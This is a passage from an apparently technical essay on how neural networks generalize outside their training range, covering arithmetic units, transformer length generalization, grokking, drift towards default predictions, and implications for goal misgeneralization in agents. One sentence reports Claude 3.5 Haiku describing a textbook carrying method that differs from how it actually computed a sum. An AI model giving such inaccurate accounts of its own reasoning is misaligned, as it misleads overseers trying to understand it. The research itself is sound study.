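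Liu and colleagues conclude that none of the architectures they tried really learned the rule, but one of their results suggests that the choice of architecture still matters a good deal. RWKV, which reads a sequence step by step and carries a running summary, got 64.4 percent of digits right on familiar pairs, 62.6 percent on missing pairs and 60.4 percent beyond the range. They discount this result because RWKV had not fitted the training data properly, which is fair if the question is whether it learned the rule exactly. But on unfamiliar problems it was right more than twice as often as the transformer that had fitted the training data almost perfectly.

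### Did a person supply the answer?

In nearly all the successes so far, somebody knew the target's form and supplied the matching function, such as sin x for a wave or logarithms for a power law. Rocha and colleagues raise this as an objection to the whole field, arguing that every known fix works because a person built in the right structure beforehand, and that more data and larger networks will not remove the need for it.

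Much of this is right as a criticism of these methods. Aguilar and colleagues found that networks with adjustable features often fail to find the right form themselves. They gave several kinds of network a task in which the answer depended only on the position in a sequence and repeated at a fixed interval. When they described the position by a sine and cosine with exactly that interval, the average error on later positions was at most about 0.2 percent. When the frequencies were adjustable, the networks could have expressed the same function, but gradient descent did not reliably find the right frequency.

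A nearly correct description can fit the training data well and still extrapolate badly. In another test, Aguilar and colleagues used sines and cosines whose frequency was 10 percent too low. The error inside the training range was 0.004, lower than the 0.008 with the correct frequency. Outside the range it was 0.258, about thirty times the error with the correct frequency. When the target depended on four repeating inputs, using the right description for only some of them gave worse results than using it for none. Choosing among these descriptions by their fit to the training data would have led to the wrong one.

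However, the help does not always need to be so specific. Snake networks find a wave's frequency themselves if given a rough estimate. Binary digits are not designed for any particular wave. In the hospital experiment, standardizing each image's colour channels worked as well as the physical model of dyes, with a score of 98.7 percent. Measurements just beyond the training range can also show which form on a list is right, as in the trials where they identified the sine every time. A person still has to write the list, but doesn't need to know which entry is correct.

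Training on many tasks might further reduce the need for a person. *When do Neural Networks Learn World Models?* (Zhang, Chen and Chen, 2025) studies this question for inputs that are each 1 or −1. Any function of such inputs is a weighted sum of products of them, and its degree is the number of inputs in its longest product, so x₁ has degree 1 and x₁x₂ has degree 2. If x₂ equals 1 in every training example, the two functions fit equally well, and a network biased towards low degree will tend to learn x₁.

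Zhang and colleagues assume such a bias and ask when a network will recover the hidden variables that generated its data, instead of learning each task directly. For a single task, computing the hidden variables adds at least as much total degree as it removes, so the bias never favors recovering them. With several tasks, the network can compute the hidden variables once and use them for every task. If there are d hidden variables, this shared solution has a lower total degree once the combined reduction across tasks exceeds d². With ten hidden variables, forty tasks that are each reduced by three degrees would be enough. Zhang and colleagues also show that the architecture affects which functions count as simple, and report that networks designed on these principles extrapolate polynomials better than conventional ones such as ReLU networks. The theory depends on the assumed bias, but it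 describes how a network could learn a useful representation without a person specifying it.

These experiments show that the way the input is described determines how a network continues a pattern, whoever supplies that description. Two networks with the same architecture, training data and training error can differ only in how their input is described, and one can be right beyond the data while the other is badly wrong. The objection matters more for anyone who wants to control the outcome, because developers would need to know how the network represents goals to supply the right form for one. That is harder to find out than whether a set of measurements repeats.

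### What this predicts about goals

A small calculation shows how the results on curves could carry over to the red-door mazes. Suppose the agent estimates the value of going to an object as

value = p·D + q·R

where D is how strongly its inputs signal a door, R is how strongly they signal red, and p and q are weights that it learns. Red is easy to detect, so let a red door have D = 1 and R = 3. Reaching one earns a reward of 1. Everything else in the training mazes has D = 0 and R = 0 and earns nothing.

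Any weights with p + 3q = 1 fit this training data perfectly. Gradient descent starting from zero changes p and q in the ratio 1 to 3, because the signals are in that ratio, so it arrives at p = 0.1 and q = 0.3. The agent then values a blue door at 0.1 and a red bucket at 0.9, so it goes to the bucket. If doors had been easier to detect, with D = 3 and R = 1, the values would be reversed and the agent would go to the blue door, even though the training rewards would be the same.

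If we add some blue doors to the first version, again with a reward of 1, the only weights that fit everything are p = 1 and q = 0, so the red bucket becomes worthless to the agent. But if blue doors are rare, they take a long time to have their full effect. When they make up 1 percent of the rewarded objects, the part of the error that distinguishes doors from red things shrinks about 1,100 times as slowly as the rest. An agent could therefore earn almost all of the available reward while still preferring red things.

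Real agents are not linear and may not compute values in this way, so the calculation is only a guide to what to look for. Together with the experiments on curves, it suggests that when training cannot separate two goals, agents will more often pursue the one that is easier for their network to represent. Changing how their inputs describe the situation should then change the goal they pursue, even if it doesn't affect their reward in training. Training on a modest number of situations with the missing combinations should also change the learned goal more than training on a much larger number of familiar ones. Some agents may pursue neither of the goals that researchers had in mind, just as one network levelled off instead of following either the sine or its Taylor polynomial. Fitted curves are a poor guide to learned goals if ease of representation makes no difference, or if agents keep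 to the proxy after long training on plenty of counterexamples.

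## Whether a network learns the rules of arithmetic or only its training range

Someone who has learned column addition on two-digit sums can add two hundred-digit numbers, because every column works the same way. A network that learned a rule like this would also work outside its training range. Ordinary networks fail at this even when the task is only to return the number they receive. In *Neural Arithmetic Logic Units*, Trask, Hill and colleagues (2018) trained small networks on this task with numbers from −5 to 5, then tested them on numbers from −1,000 to 1,000. With tanh units, the average error was 98.7 percent of the error from always answering zero. With ReLU units, it was 16.7 percent. Only a network with no activation function, whose output is always a straight-line function of its input, made practically no error.

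### Building arithmetic into the units

Trask and colleagues designed a unit whose natural continuation is arithmetic. Their neural arithmetic logic unit, or NALU, computes two candidate answers from a list of input numbers x:

a = Wx

m = exp(W log(|x| + ε))

The first line adds and subtracts inputs. The second multiplies and divides them, because adding logarithms multiplies the numbers behind them, and the tiny constant ε prevents the logarithm of zero. For the inputs 3 and 4, weights of 1 and 1 give a = 7 and m = 12, while weights of 1 and −1 give a = −1 and m = 0.75. A gate g, also computed from the inputs, mixes the two candidates:

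y = g·a + (1 − g)·m, with g = σ(Gx)

Here σ is an S-shaped function that runs from 0 to 1. With the gate fully open or shut and weights of exactly −1, 0 or 1, the unit is right for numbers of any size. Gradient descent can't search a list of three values, so Trask and colleagues built each weight from two unrestricted parameters:

W = tanh(Ŵ) ⊙ σ(M̂)

The symbol ⊙ stands for multiplying matching entries. Since tanh flattens out at −1 and 1, and σ at 0 and 1, their product tends to settle near −1, 0 or 1.

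In one test, networks had to add integers or run short programs containing additions, subtractions and if-statements. They trained on numbers below 100 and were tested on three- and four-digit numbers. All the networks solved the task within the training range, but only the one with a NALU kept working on the larger numbers. In another test, networks counted handwritten digits in a series. After training on series of ten, a version of the NALU with only the adding path had an average error of 3.3 on series of a thousand, compared with 198.5 for a standard recurrent network.

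Later work found that training often fails to find the solution that the unit can represent. Madsen and Johansen (2020), in *Neural Arithmetic Units*, repeated a task in which the network picks out two groups of inputs, sums each group and combines the sums. They trained on inputs between 1 and 2 and tested on inputs between 2 and 6, with 100 random starts. The NALU succeeded in 14 percent of runs on addition and in none on multiplication. The gate was part of the problem, because both paths improved early in training, but then the gate settled on one more or less at random and the other stopped receiving a training signal. Division also caused trouble, because a slightly negative weight on an input near zero makes the output explode.

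Madsen and Johansen replaced the NALU with separate units for addition and multiplication. Both clip their weights to the allowed range and pay a penalty of min(|w|, 1 − |w|), which is zero only at −1, 0 and 1. The multiplication unit computes

z = (w₁x₁ + 1 − w₁)(w₂x₂ + 1 − w₂)…

so that a weight of 1 includes an input and a weight of 0 replaces it with a harmless 1. The addition unit succeeded in every run and the multiplication unit in 98 percent. But a person now had to choose which unit to use, since a gate between the new units behaved just as randomly as the old one. The multiplication unit can't divide, and no unit they tested learned to multiply when the training inputs all lay between 1.1 and 1.2.

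An experiment by Madsen and Johansen shows how a network can give correct answers without learning the intended rule. An image network read handwritten digits and passed its readings to a multiplication unit. The image network could read a 9 as 81, and the multiplication unit could correct for this by giving that reading a weight of 0.1, because 0.1 × 81 + 1 − 0.1 = 9. The product would then be correct, although neither part was doing its intended job. They added another penalty to prevent this.

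Heim, Pevný and Šmídl (2020), in *Neural Power Units*, restored division and added roots. A weight of −1 on an input divides by it, and a weight of ½ takes its square root. The NALU's logarithm discards minus signs, so they used the complex logarithm, which records a minus sign as an angle of π. To multiply −3 by 2, the unit multiplies 3 by 2 and then by cos π, which is −1. For two negative numbers, the angles add up to 2π, whose cosine is 1. They trained several kinds of network on inputs from 0.1 to 2 and tested them on inputs from about −4 to 4, with only positive inputs for the square root. The table gives the median error over 20 runs.

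| Operation | Power unit | Multiplication unit | NALU | Ordinary network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.20 | 0.20 | 2.69 | 2.10 |
| Multiplication | 0.37 | 0.005 | 4.55 | 3.55 |
| Division | 0.23 | 11.40 | 3.33 | 14.16 |
| Square root | 0.03 | 0.16 | 0.03 | 0.08 |

The specialist multiplication unit is far better than anything else at multiplication but useless at division. The more operations a unit can represent, the harder it is for training to find exactly the right one. These units let a network learn rules, but mostly when someone already knows roughly which rule to expect.

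### Sums longer than any in training

Language models receive numbers as text, so their training range in arithmetic is mostly defined by the length of the numbers. If a transformer is trained on sums of up to 20 digits, its training data can cover every combination of digits and carry that occurs in a column of a 30-digit sum, yet it can still fail on the longer sum.

To add two numbers, a network has to match the digits that have the same place value. A transformer reads all the symbols at once and gets each one's position from a position encoding, a set of numbers attached to each symbol or pair of symbols. In a longer sum, matching digits sit at positions or distances that never occurred in training. According to *Stabilizing Extrapolation in Looped Transformers via Learned Stochastic Stopping* (2026), ordinary transformers struggle to add longer binary numbers unless the text includes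 explicit hints about which digits match.

Carries also make addition difficult, because the last digits of the numbers can decide the first digit of the answer. For example, 4444 + 5555 is 9999, but 4445 + 5555 is 10000. A model that writes from left to right must work out all the carries before it writes anything. *Procedural Pretraining* (2026) describes this as a mismatch between the order in which the model writes digits and the direction in which carries move. If the model writes the answer backwards, each new digit depends only on one column and the carry into it.

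Even so, the easier format doesn't ensure that a network learns column addition. In *Shattered Compositionality* (2026), small transformers trained to add four numbers learned the highest digits first, whether they wrote the answer forwards or backwards. Column addition starts with the units, but the transformers seem to have started by estimating the size of the answer.

Two methods directly address digit alignment. Index hints put the same label in front of corresponding digits. Abacus embeddings, which Sean McLeish and colleagues introduced in 2024, give every digit a code for its place within its own number. During training, the codes start from a random place, so the network also trains on codes it will need for much longer numbers. *Position as Probability* (2025) collects the results.

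| Method | Longest sums in training | Sums in the test | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abacus embeddings | 20 digits | 100 digits | 97.9% |
| Index hints with FIRE, a learned encoding of distance | 40 digits | 100 digits | 99% |
| Index hints with RoPE, a common encoding that rotates vectors | 40 digits | 100 digits | 0% |

Changing only the position encoding reduced accuracy from 99 percent to zero. Abacus embeddings work much like the sine features in the previous section, because they bring the positions in a longer sum within the training range.

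Training on related tasks can also extend the range. Cai, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Extrapolation by Association*, trained transformers on backwards addition with at most 16 digits. Networks trained only on these sums generalized little to longer ones. Networks also trained on related tasks with up to 32 digits often learned to add at that length. The related task could be subtraction, or two tasks together: adding each column without carrying, and marking where the carries fall. Copying the first of two long numbers did not help, so exposure to longer inputs isn't enough.

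The effect was unreliable. Cai and colleagues trained networks on the same data from five random starts, and only some of the networks could add the longer numbers. Accuracy on numbers of 17 to 32 digits also fluctuated during training. The transfer was strongest when the related task was between half and twice as long as the main one.

Results from 2026 vary just as much with the task. *Exact-Solution Volume and Length Generalization in Transformers* (2026) trained transformers on sequences of at most 51 symbols and tested them at 511, using 20 random starts. Accuracy was 100 percent on the simplest task, First, 82.6 percent on Majority, and either 59.6 or 85.1 percent on Index, depending on the type of transformer. *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (2026) compares nine position encodings, training on sizes from 8 to 32 and testing up to 256. It scores each design by the best of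 five runs, which is sensible for finding out what a design can learn, but someone deploying a single trained network would care more about the worst run.

Addition is simple enough for a very small network to perform, so its complexity doesn't explain why networks fail outside their training range. *Infinity Machine* (2026) describes a five-parameter transformer, designed by an AI agent in eight minutes, that correctly answered all 10,010 of its test sums of ten-digit numbers. Its position encoding is a wave that repeats every eleven places. With one symbol between two ten-digit numbers, matching digits are eleven places apart, so the wave presumably lines them up. If so, the same encoding limits the network to ten-digit numbers.

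### A network that adds by turning angles

The clearest case of a network finding a rule by itself comes from modular arithmetic, where numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock, so 9 + 7 = 4 modulo 12. In 2022 Alethea Power and colleagues at OpenAI trained small transformers on part of the table for such operations and tested them on the rest. On one task, division modulo 97, a network fitted the training half almost perfectly within a thousand steps, but needed close to a million to do equally well on the other half. The researchers called this delayed generalization "grokking".

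In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues worked out how a network had learned to add modulo 113 after training on 30 percent of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. The network turned each number into the sines and cosines of a few angles and used them to add the angles.

The 12-hour clock makes the method easy to follow. Each hour is 30 degrees, so 9 becomes 270° and 7 becomes 210°. The network has the cosine and sine of each, which are 0 and −1 for 9, and −0.87 and −0.5 for 7. The standard formulas for the sum of two angles give

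cos(270° + 210°) = 0 × (−0.87) − (−1) × (−0.5) = −0.5

sin(270° + 210°) = (−1) × (−0.87) + 0 × (−0.5) = 0.87

These are the cosine and sine of 120°, which is four o'clock. The network scores each candidate answer by the cosine of the difference between its angle and 120°. The right answer, 4, scores 1, but 3 and 5 score 0.87, which is close to 1. A second set of angles, in which each hour is 150° instead of 30°, separates them more clearly. With these angles, 4 still scores 1 but 3 and 5 score −0.87. The two scores add up to 2 for the right answer, 0 for its neighbours and at most 1 for any other number. Nanda and colleagues' network used five such sets, since neighbouring numbers on a 113-hour clock are much closer together.

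They also found that the network first memorized the training pairs, then gradually built the angle method during the delay, while its answers to new pairs were still mostly wrong. Those answers improved sharply when the network discarded the memorized answers. Training included a penalty on large parameters, which favours one compact rule over thousands of separate facts. Anyone who tested the network early would have concluded that it could only memorize.

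This is strong evidence that gradient descent can find a rule nobody supplied, but it isn't evidence of extrapolation. Each number from 0 to 112 enters the network as its own symbol, with its own learned values, and practically all of them occur in the training pairs. The test pairs come from the same finite table and are scattered at random among the training pairs, unlike the missing block of combinations in Coper. The network has no input for 113, so the experiment can't test what the network does beyond its range.

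The same caution applies to a harder task in *Represented Is Not Computed* (2026). Transformers were given a number from 0 to 999 and learned to output a chosen digit of that number as written in another base, from 2 to 30. They were right 99.83 percent of the time on combinations of number and base that were missing from training. According to the paper, this rules out simple memorization but doesn't prove that the method works for numbers of any size.

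### How language models add

Language models use some of the same mechanisms. Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark reported in 2025 that three medium-sized models represent numbers below 100 on a kind of spiral, which combines a straight line that tracks size with circles that repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100. The models add partly by rotating these circles.

Researchers at Anthropic traced how their model Claude 3.5 Haiku calculates 36 + 59. One path estimates that the answer is about 92, and another works out that it must end in 5, because the two numbers end in 6 and 9. Together they give 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model instead described the textbook method of carrying the one. Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues likewise found that several imperfect mechanisms each push a model towards the right answer. Such methods can be very accurate for short numbers without working for numbers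 of every length.

The mistakes on longer sums fit this picture. In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) asked leading models from 2025 and earlier to add two numbers of 1 to 100 digits and "write just the answer". Accuracy fell well below 100 percent as the numbers grew, except for a model that could run code. Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro mostly erred by shifting one number sideways before adding, or by mishandling a carry where a column came to exactly 9 or 10. These two kinds of mistake accounted for 87.9, 62.9 and 92.4 percent of their errors, respectively.

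About a fifth of columns are borderline in this way. For several models, errors on these columns looked random and independent. If a model has a 5 percent chance of error on each borderline column, its chance of getting a sum with 20 of them right is 0.95²⁰, or 36 percent. GPT-5 did better when the number of digits was a multiple of three, a pattern that column addition would not produce. This is apparently because its text is split into groups of three digits.

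### What current models can do

Small networks' failures are weak evidence of what leading models can now calculate. On 31 October 2026, Mohsenvand gave ten language models 220 problems, 20 at each length (*Sketchpad*, 2026). The leading models could reason in writing before they answered. The table shows how many of the 20 problems at each length they got right.

| Model | Sums, 100 digits | Sums, 300 digits | Sums, 1,000 digits | Products, 20 digits |
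|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 20 | 18 | 19 | 20 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 20 | 19 | 17 | 20 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 20 | 18 | 9 | 20 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 19 | 18 | 2 | 20 |

Most of Gemini's and DeepSeek's failures on the longest sums happened because they reached the output limit. Claude's score of 17 out of 20 corresponds to roughly one error per 6,000 digits, which is better than most people would manage.

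Written steps account for much of this. In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026) tested models with reasoning switched off, so they had to answer at once. Qwen3.5-397B, an open model, still multiplied two four-digit numbers correctly 90.6 percent of the time. There are 81 million such pairs, so it probably calculates most of the answers instead of recalling them. But it scored close to zero on problems that chained five to seven operations. Writing out steps turns one long problem into many short ones, each more likely to be within the range the model has mastered.

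### When a test can show that a network has the rule

The few remaining errors of GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 were complete, confident-looking answers. Such errors raise the question of whether testing could ever establish that a model will be right at every length. Mohsenvand answers it precisely, with computer-checked proofs.

His system, Sketchpad, adds a small set of trained weights to a model with 0.8 billion parameters. An ordinary program lays the sum out on a grid and shows the model a carry, a top digit and a bottom digit. The model returns the result for that column, and the program writes it down and moves to the next column. The carry can be blank or 1, and each digit can be blank or anything from 0 to 9, so there are only 2 × 11 × 11 = 242 possible views. A thousand-digit sum uses the same 242 views as a four-digit one, so if the model gets all of them right, it gets sums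 of every length right. Including multiplication, division and the other operations, there are 2,446 views, and the trained model got every one right. It also solved all 220 problems, while the same model without Sketchpad solved at most 23.

The guarantee no longer holds if each step can also read the steps before it, as in ordinary written reasoning. For any finite set of tests, Mohsenvand constructs a network that passes them all and fails on a longer problem. A small disturbance in the network grows with the number of steps and becomes large enough to change an answer only after the longest test. Like the impossibility results for goals, this shows that such a network can exist but does not show that training is likely to produce one.

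Sketchpad comes closest to making the training range irrelevant, because it only gives the network inputs from within that range. A person supplied the column method and the program that carries it out, and the network learned a finite table. For a network that also has to find the method, the best evidence that it has learned the rules still comes from many tests at lengths it hasn't seen, preferably repeated over several training runs from different random initializations.

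### What this predicts about goals

In one experiment by Trask and colleagues, an agent on a five-by-five grid had to reach a red square at an exact time T, which it was given as a number. Training used values of T from 5 to 12, and both a standard agent and one with an added arithmetic unit mastered the training tasks. When given a later time, the standard agent still went to the square at time 12. The agent with the arithmetic unit arrived on time for values up to 19 but never arrived for values above 20.

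The standard agent's behaviour resembles goal misgeneralization, since it competently did something other than what it was instructed to do. The other agent's failure above 20 looks more like a breakdown. Training reward did not indicate that either failure would occur, or which agent would follow the instruction further. Trask and colleagues suspect that the arithmetic unit would have helped more if the number had not also reached the agent's memory by another route.

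If goals behave like arithmetic, an agent will learn the intended goal as a rule only if its architecture, observation format and training data make that rule easy to express. Otherwise, it will tend to learn separate tricks that work in familiar situations. An agent that goes to doors in every training maze might have one method for red doors and another for doors at the end of corridors, but none for a blue door in an open room.

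If learned goals generalize as arithmetic does, practising related goals in a wider range of situations should extend the intended goal, just as practising subtraction extended the range over which networks could add. Exposure to varied situations with nothing relevant to learn should do little. Good behaviour in new combinations of familiar things should be only weak evidence of good behaviour with unfamiliar things. Longer training might replace tricks that work only in the training range with a general rule, in which case the agent's behaviour in new situations would change well after its training reward had stopped improving.

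Goals may be harder to learn than sums because nobody can list 242 cases that settle what counts as helping someone. But a network may learn a goal more easily if its earlier training has already given it a good way to represent that goal. The prediction would be wrong if agents without such a representation regularly kept pursuing the intended goal in situations far from their training.

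## Whether the small-network results carry over to large, pretrained networks

Most of the networks that failed to extrapolate curves and sums were small, took only a few numbers or digits as input, and started training from random parameters. The networks in current AI systems are much larger, process whole images or long texts, and usually learn a new task after pretraining on a broad range of other data. Input size and pretraining both change how a network responds to unfamiliar inputs.

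### Drifting towards the average answer

The usual expectation is that an image classifier will give arbitrary and overconfident answers to images unlike any in its training. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found a more regular pattern. As the images became stranger, the predictions tended to drift towards a single answer, which was often close to the optimal constant solution. This is the answer that gives the lowest average training loss if the network ignores its input. It is the value c that minimizes

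[L(c, y₁) + L(c, y₂) + … + L(c, yₙ)] / n

where y₁ to yₙ are the correct training answers and L is the loss. With squared error, c is the average of the training answers. For a classifier that gives each class a probability, c is the share of each class in the training data. A classifier trained on equal numbers of ten kinds of object would therefore drift towards giving each kind 10 percent.

Kang and colleagues trained networks on eight datasets, seven of images and one of product reviews, and tested them on inputs that differed from the training data, such as blurred faces, sketches instead of photographs, and skin lesions from patients in other countries. To measure how much each test set differed, they trained a second, simpler classifier to tell its inputs from the training inputs. The easier it was to tell them apart, the closer the main network's predictions were to the optimal constant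 solution. The trend held for three kinds of loss, and for both transformers and convolutional networks, a common design for images.

Some of the networks estimated a value together with its uncertainty, and their uncertainty grew as the inputs became stranger. This counts against the simpler explanation that strange inputs make all of a network's outputs smaller, which would make a classifier less confident but would also shrink the estimated uncertainty. The result for reviews is weaker evidence, because Kang and colleagues kept only the unfamiliar reviews that the network had misclassified, and a network is often less sure of those anyway.

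### Why the input stops mattering

A network with two inputs and no bends shows how this can happen. Let

f(x₁, x₂) = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

and suppose the correct answer is 5 + 3x₁. In training, x₁ is spread evenly between −1 and 1, and x₂ is always 0. Gradient descent starting from zero reaches b = 5 and w₁ = 3, but it never changes w₂, because w₂ has no effect on the training answers. For the new input (0, 1), the network then gives 5, the average training answer. The input has nothing in the direction the network responds to, so only the bias b is left.

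In deep networks, Kang and colleagues found that something similar happens gradually. Training inputs produce activity in a few directions, and the weights of the next layer respond mainly to those directions. Unfamiliar inputs produce more activity in other directions, so each later layer passes on a weaker signal, and the final output depends mostly on the biases. When Kang and colleagues calculated what networks would output if the signal at a late layer were zero, the result closely matched the optimal constant solution.

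They saw the same weakening in a larger network trained on ImageNet, a big collection of photographs. Their theory suggests that size may even strengthen the effect. In a simplified type of deep ReLU network, training pushes each layer towards responding to a single direction, more strongly as the network gets deeper and wider.

### A network that learns when to abstain

Drifting towards a constant can be useful if the constant is a cautious choice. Kang and colleagues demonstrated this with photographs of ten kinds of object. Naming the right kind earned a reward of +1, naming a wrong one earned −4, and abstaining earned 0. If a network ignores the photograph, naming any particular kind earns on average

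0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−4) = −3.5

so abstaining is better. They trained a network to predict the reward for each choice and took the choice with the highest prediction. As they added noise to the photographs, the predicted rewards moved towards −3.5 for every kind of object and 0 for abstaining, and the system abstained more and more often.

An ordinary classifier, trained only to name the object, almost never abstained, since abstaining was never the correct label. The two systems earned similar rewards on familiar images, but on all four datasets, the system that predicted rewards increasingly outperformed the classifier as the images became less familiar. Performance in training therefore gave little indication of which system would be cautious on unfamiliar images.

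The caution came from the choice of rewards. If the penalty for a wrong answer had been only 0.1, the average reward for naming an object at random would have been 0.1 − 0.09 = 0.01, slightly more than for abstaining. The same drift would then have led the system to guess.

### Strange inputs that do not lead to the default

Kang and colleagues also report cases where predictions moved away from the optimal constant solution. One involved adversarial inputs, which are images deliberately altered to make a network fail. In a network that classified handwritten digits, these images produced stronger activity than unaltered ones did, perhaps because the alterations push activity into the directions that the weights respond to.

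Another exception came from networks that estimated people's ages from photographs. Blurring the faces moved the estimates towards the constant, but adding speckled noise made the networks predict higher ages. Kang and colleagues suspect that the networks had learned to treat uneven texture as wrinkles. An input can thus be very unlike the training data and still contain a lot of a feature the network relies on.

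These exceptions matter for agents that choose their own inputs. Drift towards a constant could keep such an agent from overvaluing strange situations it meets by chance. But an agent that searches for high values does something close to constructing adversarial inputs, for which the drift failed. Kang and colleagues tested only single decisions and left multi-step problems to later work.

*Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (2024) later tested the idea on Llama 2, a language model, using the version with 7 billion parameters. The experiment varied only the answers the model learned to give to unfamiliar questions during fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of examples). One version learned the correct answers even to questions it had no knowledge about, and another learned to answer such questions with "I don't know". Both were mostly right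 on familiar questions. As new questions became less familiar, the first version gave more and more wrong answers, while the second increasingly replied "I don't know". The default came from the unfamiliar part of the fine-tuning data, not from the average of all of it. With reinforcement learning, the default is whatever earns the highest average reward on the unfamiliar examples.

### Why some networks level off and others do not

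Rocha and colleagues argue that drift towards a constant and endless straight-line extrapolation by ReLU networks both occur, but in different networks. Class probabilities must stay between 0 and 1, so they cannot keep growing. Many large networks also contain normalization layers, which limit the size of the signal. When inputs are high-dimensional, the output for a sufficiently strange input may depend on little more than the network's biases. Rocha and colleagues therefore restrict the claim of unlimited growth to networks with unbounded outputs and no normalization.

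Another difference is the size of the inputs. The two-input network gives 5 for (0, 1) but 35 for (10, 0), because the second input lies ten times as far along a direction the network has learned to respond to. In the experiments on curves, x became larger. Pixels, however, have a fixed range, so a strange image differs from the training images mainly in its pattern. This may be why Kang and colleagues found similar weakening of the signal in networks with and without normalization layers.

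Normalization has a large effect when the input does become larger. Layer normalization, a common type, subtracts the average of a layer's values from each value and divides by their spread. The values 3, 6 and 9 become about −1.22, 0 and 1.22. If an input ten times as large produces 30, 60 and 90, those become the same three numbers, so later layers receive the same values for both inputs.

*Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* (Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne, 2025) proves that a single layer-normalization layer is enough to bound the average output of infinitely wide networks, however far the input is from the training data. It also shows that without one, some training sets lead to outputs that grow without limit. In experiments with small networks trained on a sine, a straight line and a parabola, plain ReLU networks continued whatever trend they had at the edge of the data,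 while those with a normalization layer soon levelled off, wherever in the network the layer was. The guarantee depends on training as well as architecture, because, as the paper shows, a network with layer normalization can have parameters that fit the data perfectly and still give arbitrarily large outputs.

A network's output can level off far from the average answer. Rocha and colleagues trained a network of S-shaped units on x² between −3 and 3, where the average value is 3. Outside that range, its output levelled off near 20 on one side and 23 on the other. A bounded output is also not necessarily more accurate, since some targets are straight lines.

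Rocha and colleagues consider the drift to a constant the more dangerous failure in some respects, because a plausible middling answer arouses less suspicion than an absurdly large one. That worry is reasonable for a forecast that someone reads without checking, but it applies less to the system that abstained, because its default made clear that it had no answer. Developers can sometimes choose the default, but only if they know that the network will return to it.

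### Networks that have already seen many functions

When a network is trained on the sine alone, only its architecture and training method favour one continuation over another. In a pretrained network, earlier training also favours some continuations, an influence researchers call the pretrained prior. Experiments on in-context learning reveal this prior. The network receives a few examples in its input and has to answer a new question of the same kind while its parameters stay fixed.

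In *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?*, Garg, Tsipras and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer on sequences of input-output pairs, each generated by a different random linear function of 20 variables. On a scale where always answering zero has an error of 1, the transformer's error on new functions was 0.02 after 20 examples and 0.0006 after 40. Its training data included 32 million functions, but predicting with even the closest of these would have given an error of about 0.2, so the transformer was not just retrieving a memorized function.

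Training the transformer this way also avoided a problem that Xu and colleagues had found in ordinary ReLU networks, which extrapolate a linear function badly if some inputs are always positive in training. Garg and colleagues kept the sign of each variable fixed across the 40 examples, then tested the transformer on inputs with other combinations of signs. Its error rose only to 0.004. The examples did not cover those directions, but the transformer had learned to fit linear functions, and a linear function that fits the examples is also correct for the new inputs.

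When the examples contained no information about the new input's direction, the transformer answered close to zero. Zero is the average over all the random functions, so this is the same kind of default that Kang and colleagues observed. The transformer was less reliable on unusually large inputs. Tripling the inputs raised the error to 0.58, while tripling the function's weights, which makes the answers just as large, raised it only to 0.028, so the main difficulty was the size of the inputs.

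Garg and colleagues also trained transformers on more complicated families of functions, including small ReLU networks and decision trees, which compute an output through a series of yes-or-no tests. Given 100 examples from a new tree, the transformer had an error of 0.12, compared with 0.62 for XGBoost, a standard method for fitting trees.

In *Pretraining Data Mixtures Enable Narrow Model Selection Capabilities in Transformer Models*, Yadlowsky, Doshi and Tripuraneni (2023) pretrained transformers on several families of functions. A transformer trained on both linear functions that use all 20 variables and linear functions that use only two did about as well on each kind as a transformer trained on that kind alone. Another learned both straight lines and waves, and continued whichever kind its examples came from.

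Bayes' rule describes what an ideal learner would do here. If half the pretraining functions are lines and half are waves, and the examples are nine times as probable under waves as under lines, the probability of a wave is 90 percent. But a function outside both families has a prior of zero, so no number of examples can raise its probability above zero.

The failures fit this description. Given examples from the sum of a line and a wave, the transformer did reasonably well when one part dominated. When both contributed substantially, its predictions were erratic, even though it had learned lines and waves separately. It also failed on waves with extreme frequencies, which made up only about 100 of the billion functions in its training. Yadlowsky and colleagues conclude that in-context learning may depend more on how widely the pretraining data cover the possible functions than on any general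 ability to extrapolate.

Those networks had only 9.5 million parameters and were not trained on any text. A large language model's training data is so varied that few tasks fall as clearly outside it as the sum of a line and a wave did for those networks. Researchers also rarely know exactly what the data contains, so it is hard to tell which tasks fall outside it.

### A polynomial continued as a wave

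Aguilar and colleagues tested two larger pretrained networks on the sine and its ninth-degree Taylor polynomial. TabPFN makes predictions from tables of data, and TimesFM forecasts how a series of measurements will continue. With their parameters fixed, both received 128 exact values between −π and π and had to predict the curve from π to 3π. For comparison, the table includes a method that searches for a short polynomial formula. As before, always answering zero would score 100 percent.

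| Method | Data came from | Error against the sine | Error against the polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFN, given x | Sine | 226.2% | 101.0% |
| TabPFN, given x | Polynomial | 224.0% | 101.0% |
| TabPFN, given sin x and cos x | Sine | 0.1% | 99.8% |
| TimesFM | Sine | 8.9% | 99.8% |
| TimesFM | Polynomial | 9.5% | 99.8% |
| TimesFM, also given sin x and cos x | Sine | 1.0% | 99.8% |
| Search for a polynomial | Sine | over 9,999% | 42.5% |
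| Search for a polynomial | Polynomial | over 9,999% | 0.0% |

TimesFM continued the polynomial's data as a sine wave, even though the data covered only one cycle and had not yet repeated. The data were sufficient to identify the polynomial, because the search for a formula found it. However, that search made the opposite mistake on data from the sine, which it continued as a polynomial. Since the two sets of data were nearly identical, the difference must come from the biases each method had before it was given the data. TimesFM's bias came from pretraining, presumably because recorded series, such as temperatures or sales, often go through regular cycles.

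The network trained from scratch on the sine had done worse than always answering zero, so pretraining helped TimesFM when the true function was a wave. It helped because the prior matched the function. On the polynomial's data, the same prior produced a confident, orderly continuation that was completely wrong.

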